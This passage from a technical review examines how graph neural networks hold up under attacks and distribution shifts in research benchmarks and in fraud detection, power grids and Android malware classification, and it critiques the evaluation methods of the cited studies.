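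The researchers then used PR-BCD to change between 5% and 25% of the links in the test graphs of Cora, Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv. ProGTA's accuracy fell less than that of GTrans and three defences, including GCN-Jaccard, and its advantage was clearest when the attack changed a large share of the links. This result and the similar test of Matcha are evidence that adaptation can repair some of the damage from an attack.

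Wu and colleagues explain the result by treating an attack as similar to a concept shift, because both make a model's existing boundary between classes wrong for the new data. But in a real concept shift the correct labels for given inputs have changed, whereas an attacker usually wants the model to mislabel a node whose correct label has not changed. A method that restores the old boundary is therefore suitable for defending against an attack, but may be wrong for a concept shift.

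ProGTA also penalises differences in class shares between the source and target graphs. If fraud is more common at the lender than at the bank, this penalty pushes the model to find too little fraud at the lender, just as matching representations does. The penalty may help under attack, when the true class shares have not changed, but may do harm under label shift.

None of the attacks on ProGTA targeted the adaptation step. A fraudster who knew the bank adapts its model could create many accounts that look halfway between honest and fraudulent, so that the update moves the boundary in the fraudster's favour.

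## Evidence from fraud detection, power grids and malware (2019 to 2026)

Most of the evidence on combined hazards comes from standard research graphs, with shifts and perturbations that researchers created. Data from fraud detection, power grids and malware are closer to actual use, but only some of them record real events. The main Bitcoin dataset spans the closure of a dark market, but power-grid researchers simulate line failures, and the main malware benchmark artificially divides real apps into familiar and new types.

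### The closure of a dark market

Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released the Elliptic dataset with *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. Its nodes are 203,769 Bitcoin transactions, and its 234,355 links show money flowing from one transaction to the next. The company Elliptic labelled 42,019 transactions as licit and 4,545 as illicit because scammers, ransomware groups or similar actors had initiated them. The rest have no label. The data come in 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Each step covers less than three hours, and no links join different steps.

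The researchers trained models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an F1 score of 78.8%. A GCN scored 62.8%, and EvolveGCN, which updates a GCN's weights from step to step, scored 72.0%. The random forest does not process links, but 72 of its 166 features summarise neighbouring transactions. Without those features it scored 69.4%. The links were therefore useful, but the GCN used them less effectively than the random forest did through simple summaries.

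A dark market closed at step 43, and every method did poorly afterwards. (Zhang and colleagues, who tested GOAT on these data, place the closure at step 7, but step 43 comes from Weber and colleagues, who created the dataset.) *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data run from January 2016 to October 2017, which puts the closure in about July 2017. Even a random forest retrained after every step with all the correct labels could not reliably find new illicit transactions, and a real investigator would rarely have those labels within two weeks.

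Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, gives results for single steps with a GraphSAGE model:

| Time step | Illicit share of labelled transactions | F1 | Illicit transactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| 38 | 14.7% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
| 42 | 11.1% | 34.6% | 36.0% |
| 43 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| 49 | 11.8% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The model was already getting worse before the market closed. Maganti attributes the later collapse to label shift, because illicit transactions suddenly became rare. Such a shift does lower F1, because a larger share of a model's flags are then wrong.

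But label shift alone does not change what illicit transactions look like, so the model should have kept finding about the same share of them. In Maganti's results, that share fell from 36.0% to 5.6% in one step, and it was 4.0% at step 49, when illicit transactions were as common as in training. The illicit transactions or their neighbourhoods must therefore have changed. This also helps explain why retraining failed, since the first steps after the closure contained very few examples of the new kind.

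Maganti also compared models over the whole test period, with ten runs each. The random forest scored 82.1%, GraphSAGE 68.9%, a neural network that did not use links 54.9% and a GCN 50.3%. Maganti presents the random forest's lead as a reversal of earlier findings, and says Weber and colleagues' random forest scored 64%. They reported 78.8%, so the random forest was already ahead in their study. Maganti used test scores to decide when to stop training the neural networks. This should have raised those networks' scores, so the random forest's lead is probably real.

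GraphSAGE did far worse, at 29.4%, when the unlabelled test transactions were present during training. Maganti blames links between training and test transactions, but Elliptic has no links between time steps. A possible cause is batch normalisation, which uses averages over all the nodes present.

### Features that contain the future

Elliptic kept the meaning of the features in its Bitcoin dataset secret to protect its intellectual property. Šafář and colleagues worked out what 151 of the 166 features mean by comparing them with the public Bitcoin ledger. Only 21 of the 94 "local" features describe the transaction itself. The others summarise the Bitcoin addresses involved, using each address's history up to a date after the end of the test period. A model tested on a transaction from 2017 therefore receives information that was not available in 2017.

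The same addresses also appear in both the training and test data. Each address contributes the same summary every time, and a transaction's label depends on who controls the addresses that sent the money. A model can therefore score well by recognising addresses it has already seen, without learning what illicit behaviour looks like. Both flaws tend to raise scores, which suggests that the scores before the collapse were too high but does not explain why they fell after step 43.

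Later work shows how much test conditions matter. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a random forest's average precision, which measures how well it ranks illicit transactions above licit ones, fell from 92.5% on validation data to 53.7% on later time steps. The researchers computed their own graph features using only links that existed at the time. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen report in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (2026) that those features alone reached only 5% and did not help when added to Elliptic's features.

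Liang and colleagues examined Elliptic++, an extension of the Elliptic dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions. Its standard split ignores time, and its 55 features summarise each address's entire history. They recomputed the features from the public ledger, using only what was known at the time of each prediction, and tested on addresses that appeared later. A random forest's F1 fell from 84.6% to 29.1%, no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. They did not retest GNNs, but GNNs tested with the original split and features also had access to later information.

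### Fraudsters who disguise their links

The market closure changed the data all at once, but individual fraudsters also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Drawing on earlier studies of online fraud, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe two kinds of disguise in *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*. In feature camouflage, a fraudster makes a fake review look ordinary, for example by adding special characters that confuse text filters. In relation camouflage, the fraudster connects to reputable users or posts ordinary reviews, so that averaging over neighbours hides the fraud.

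Their method, CARE-GNN, filters neighbours before averaging:

1. A small network, trained on labels from experts, scores how suspicious each node looks from its own numbers.
2. For each type of link, such as "same user" or "same internet address", the model ranks a node's neighbours by how close their scores are to the node's own.
3. It keeps only the closest share $p$ of them. During training, it raises or lowers $p$ in small steps, depending on whether the average difference in scores is shrinking.
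4. It averages the remaining neighbours for each type of link, then combines the results.

Suppose a fake review has a score of 0.9 and its four neighbours have scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The four neighbours average 0.4, which makes the review look fairly harmless. With $p = 0.5$, the model keeps only the first two, and the average rises to 0.75.

Like GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, CARE-GNN filters neighbours by similarity, but it compares how suspicious two nodes look, which can matter more than whether their features are alike. Dou and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier fraud detectors on two real datasets. However, the filter depends on the suspicion score. If a fraudster disguises its features well enough to get a low score, such as 0.1, the filter will keep its honest neighbours and remove the fraudulent ones.

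Separating types of link can also preserve patterns that reveal fraud. *SCFCRC* (2025) gives the example of fraudsters who connect to normal users through one type of link but mainly to each other through another. A model that merges the two types would lose the second, more revealing pattern.

Organised groups could go further by creating new accounts to make their existing fraud look harmless. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates this by adding nodes to graphs in cases of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Its attack, MonTi, designs the features and links of all the new nodes together, and it did more damage than earlier attacks of this kind on five real graphs. Because the gangs were simulated, the results show what a gang could do but don't measure how often real gangs do it.

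### When a power line fails

In a power grid, a change to the graph usually changes the correct answer. If two parallel lines each carry 60% of their capacity and one fails, the other must carry 120%. A model that kept its old prediction would be over-robust, as Gosch and colleagues defined the term.

Ghamizi, Bojchevski and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for such cases, *SafePowerGraph*. A grid consists of buses, which are connection points for generators, consumers and lines. In the power flow task, a GNN predicts the voltages and flows that result from a given supply and demand. In optimal power flow, it also has to find the cheapest output for each generator that respects the grid's limits. Any valid answer must satisfy physical equations, one of which is

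$$P_i = V_i \sum_{k} V_k \big( G_{ik} \cos(\theta_i - \theta_k) + B_{ik} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_k) \big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the net power entering the grid at bus $i$, $V_i$ is the voltage there, and $\theta_i$ is the phase angle, which measures the timing of the alternating current. $G_{ik}$ and $B_{ik}$ describe the line between buses $i$ and $k$. When that line fails, both become zero, and voltages and angles elsewhere may have to change to satisfy the equations again.

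The benchmark represents each line as a node connected to the buses at its ends. For each grid, the researchers trained on 800 cases in which only demand varied, following a real record of consumption. They tested on similar cases, cases with one randomly chosen line removed, and cases with new generation prices. A conventional solver supplied the correct answers.

The table gives squared errors on the optimal power flow task. The "slack bus" is the reference point that balances supply and demand. Reactive power is power that moves back and forth and helps maintain the voltage.

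| Grid | Error in the equations, demand changes only | Error in the equations, line removed | Slack bus reactive power, demand changes only | Slack bus reactive power, new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | $6.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.013 |
| 30 buses | $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0003 |
| 118 buses | $2.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.014 | $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.19 |

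Losing a line hardly affected the equation errors on the two small grids but made them about 7,000 times as large on the 118-bus grid. New prices raised the equation error on that grid to 2.52, more than a million times its usual level. Prices never varied in the training cases, so the models could not learn how prices affect the best output. This result is therefore stronger evidence about what training data must include than about a weakness of GNNs.

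In the journal version of the study, Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to five grids, the largest with 13,659 buses. Price changes were again the hardest test, and graph attention networks were consistently the most accurate. Adding the physical equations to the training objective reduced violations of those equations after line failures by up to a factor of ten. But in the 2024 experiments with new prices on the 118-bus grid, the same change increased all six kinds of prediction error.

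Line failures are common. Ghamizi and colleagues cite 1,972 major disturbances in the Nordic power grids in 2022, associated with 1,345 faults on overhead lines. But their tests use simulated failures and include only cases for which the solver found a solution. This filter may exclude the most dangerous failures, after which the grid has no safe way to meet demand.

### Small average errors and physical limits

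According to Ghamizi and colleagues, voltage should ideally stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its intended value, and anything above 1.10 times is unsafe. A line should carry less than 80% of its capacity, and more than 100% is dangerous.

Suppose a GNN predicts the voltage exactly at 117 of 118 buses. At the last one it predicts 1.06, but the true value is 1.12. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{(1.12 - 1.06)^2}{118} \approx 0.00003$$

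which looks excellent, although the model has missed an unsafe voltage. The benchmark therefore also counts a predicted solution as invalid if even one component breaks a limit.

That check can also fail, because it applies to the model's output and not to the real grid. In this example, the predicted 1.06 passes because it is below 1.10. Similarly, in the tests on the 118-bus grid, removing a line had little effect on how often predictions broke the limits, but the predictions satisfied the equations much less well. Training had penalised outputs outside the limits, so a model could stay within them while predicting a state that the grid cannot be in. An operator therefore needs to check predictions against both the limits and the equations.

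### New types of Android malware

Analysts can represent an app as a graph whose nodes are functions and whose links are calls between them. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GNNs trained on such graphs recognise new types of malware. The models sorted apps into five categories: adware, trojans, downloaders, unwanted ad displays and harmless apps.

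For the main test, the researchers kept the categories but replaced the specific types. For example, the adware was of a type called Airpush in training and Startapp in the test. The harmless apps in the test were new examples. At first, the models' only features were the degrees of each function and its neighbours.

The researchers then added two kinds of feature. One described each function's name, instructions and access to the phone. The other was a list of numbers that a language model produced from the function's code. Many functions belong to Android itself and have no code in the app, so they either filled the gaps with zeros or removed those functions from the graph.

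| Accuracy | GCN | GIN | GPS | Exphormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar types, degree features | 85.7% | 90.4% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| New types, degree features | 48.1% | 47.4% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| New types, degree features, best test-time adaptation | 48.8% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 50.1% |
| New types, richer features | 60.3% | 61.6% | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| New types, richer features, best test-time adaptation | 63.4% | 62.0% | 56.5% | 59.7% |
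| New types, degree features, further training on labelled examples | 81.4% | 86.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| New types, richer features, further training on labelled examples | 96.8% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

GPS and Exphormer are graph transformers, which can also combine information from nodes that are not directly linked. They were the most accurate on familiar types but had no advantage on new ones.

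Richer features recovered 9 to 14 percentage points. Test-time adaptation with Tent, T3A or GTrans recovered almost nothing without those features. Both results are slightly optimistic, because the table shows whichever of several settings scored best on the new types. Labelled examples helped far more, but the high scores in the last two rows cover the full dataset, which may include apps that the models had just trained on.

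A model that labels a trojan "adware" has made an error but still raised an alarm, so an accuracy of 48% does not mean that half the malware escaped. But the overall accuracy also includes harmless apps, which may make the damage to malware classification look smaller than it was. The five categories are equally large, so if the models still recognised 93% of harmless apps, their accuracy on the four malware categories was only about 37%.

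The apps are real, but the change does not reflect how malware developed over time. Tran and colleagues wanted to split the data by date but found too few suitable examples. They also did not test the richer features against a malware author who tries to evade them, and function names in particular are easy to change.

### Labels, causes and costs

Power grid operators can check a GNN's answer immediately, without knowing the correct one, by testing whether it satisfies the physical equations. This check would have exposed the million-fold rise in error after the price changes, and the operator could have switched to the slower solver. Fraud and malware detection have no equivalent check. Determining whether a Bitcoin transaction is illicit takes an investigation, and undetected fraud may never be labeled correctly. Developers also need labels for new malware before they can train on it,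 which Tran and colleagues note makes further training unrealistic against a previously unseen attack.

The causes of change also differ. Storms and equipment faults do not respond to the model, and the number to consider is limited. The 118-bus grid has 177 lines, so a developer can test every single-line failure for any one pattern of demand. Fraudsters and malware authors can look for whatever the model misses, so accuracy on past data is weaker evidence in those fields, and adaptive attacks are a more relevant test. The market closure was an outside event that changed the behaviour of many users at once.

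A single error matters most in a power grid, where one overloaded line can fail and cause a widespread blackout, so the worst case is more important than the average. In fraud detection, errors are spread over many cases, and false alarms cause much of the harm. Weber and colleagues put the industry's usual false positive rates at over 90%. These false alarms add to investigators' work and can block innocent customers. In malware detection, missed malware can harm users until someone identifies it, and a false alarm can keep users from a legitimate app.

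Very little published evidence shows how GNNs perform in live operation. Šafář and colleagues point out that investigators cannot use models trained on the Elliptic dataset, because they cannot compute its secret features for new transactions. Ghamizi and colleagues found that few GNN methods for power grids came from grid operators rather than universities. None of the main studies on fraud detection, power grids or malware followed a deployed GNN over time or reported how often its users had to correct it.
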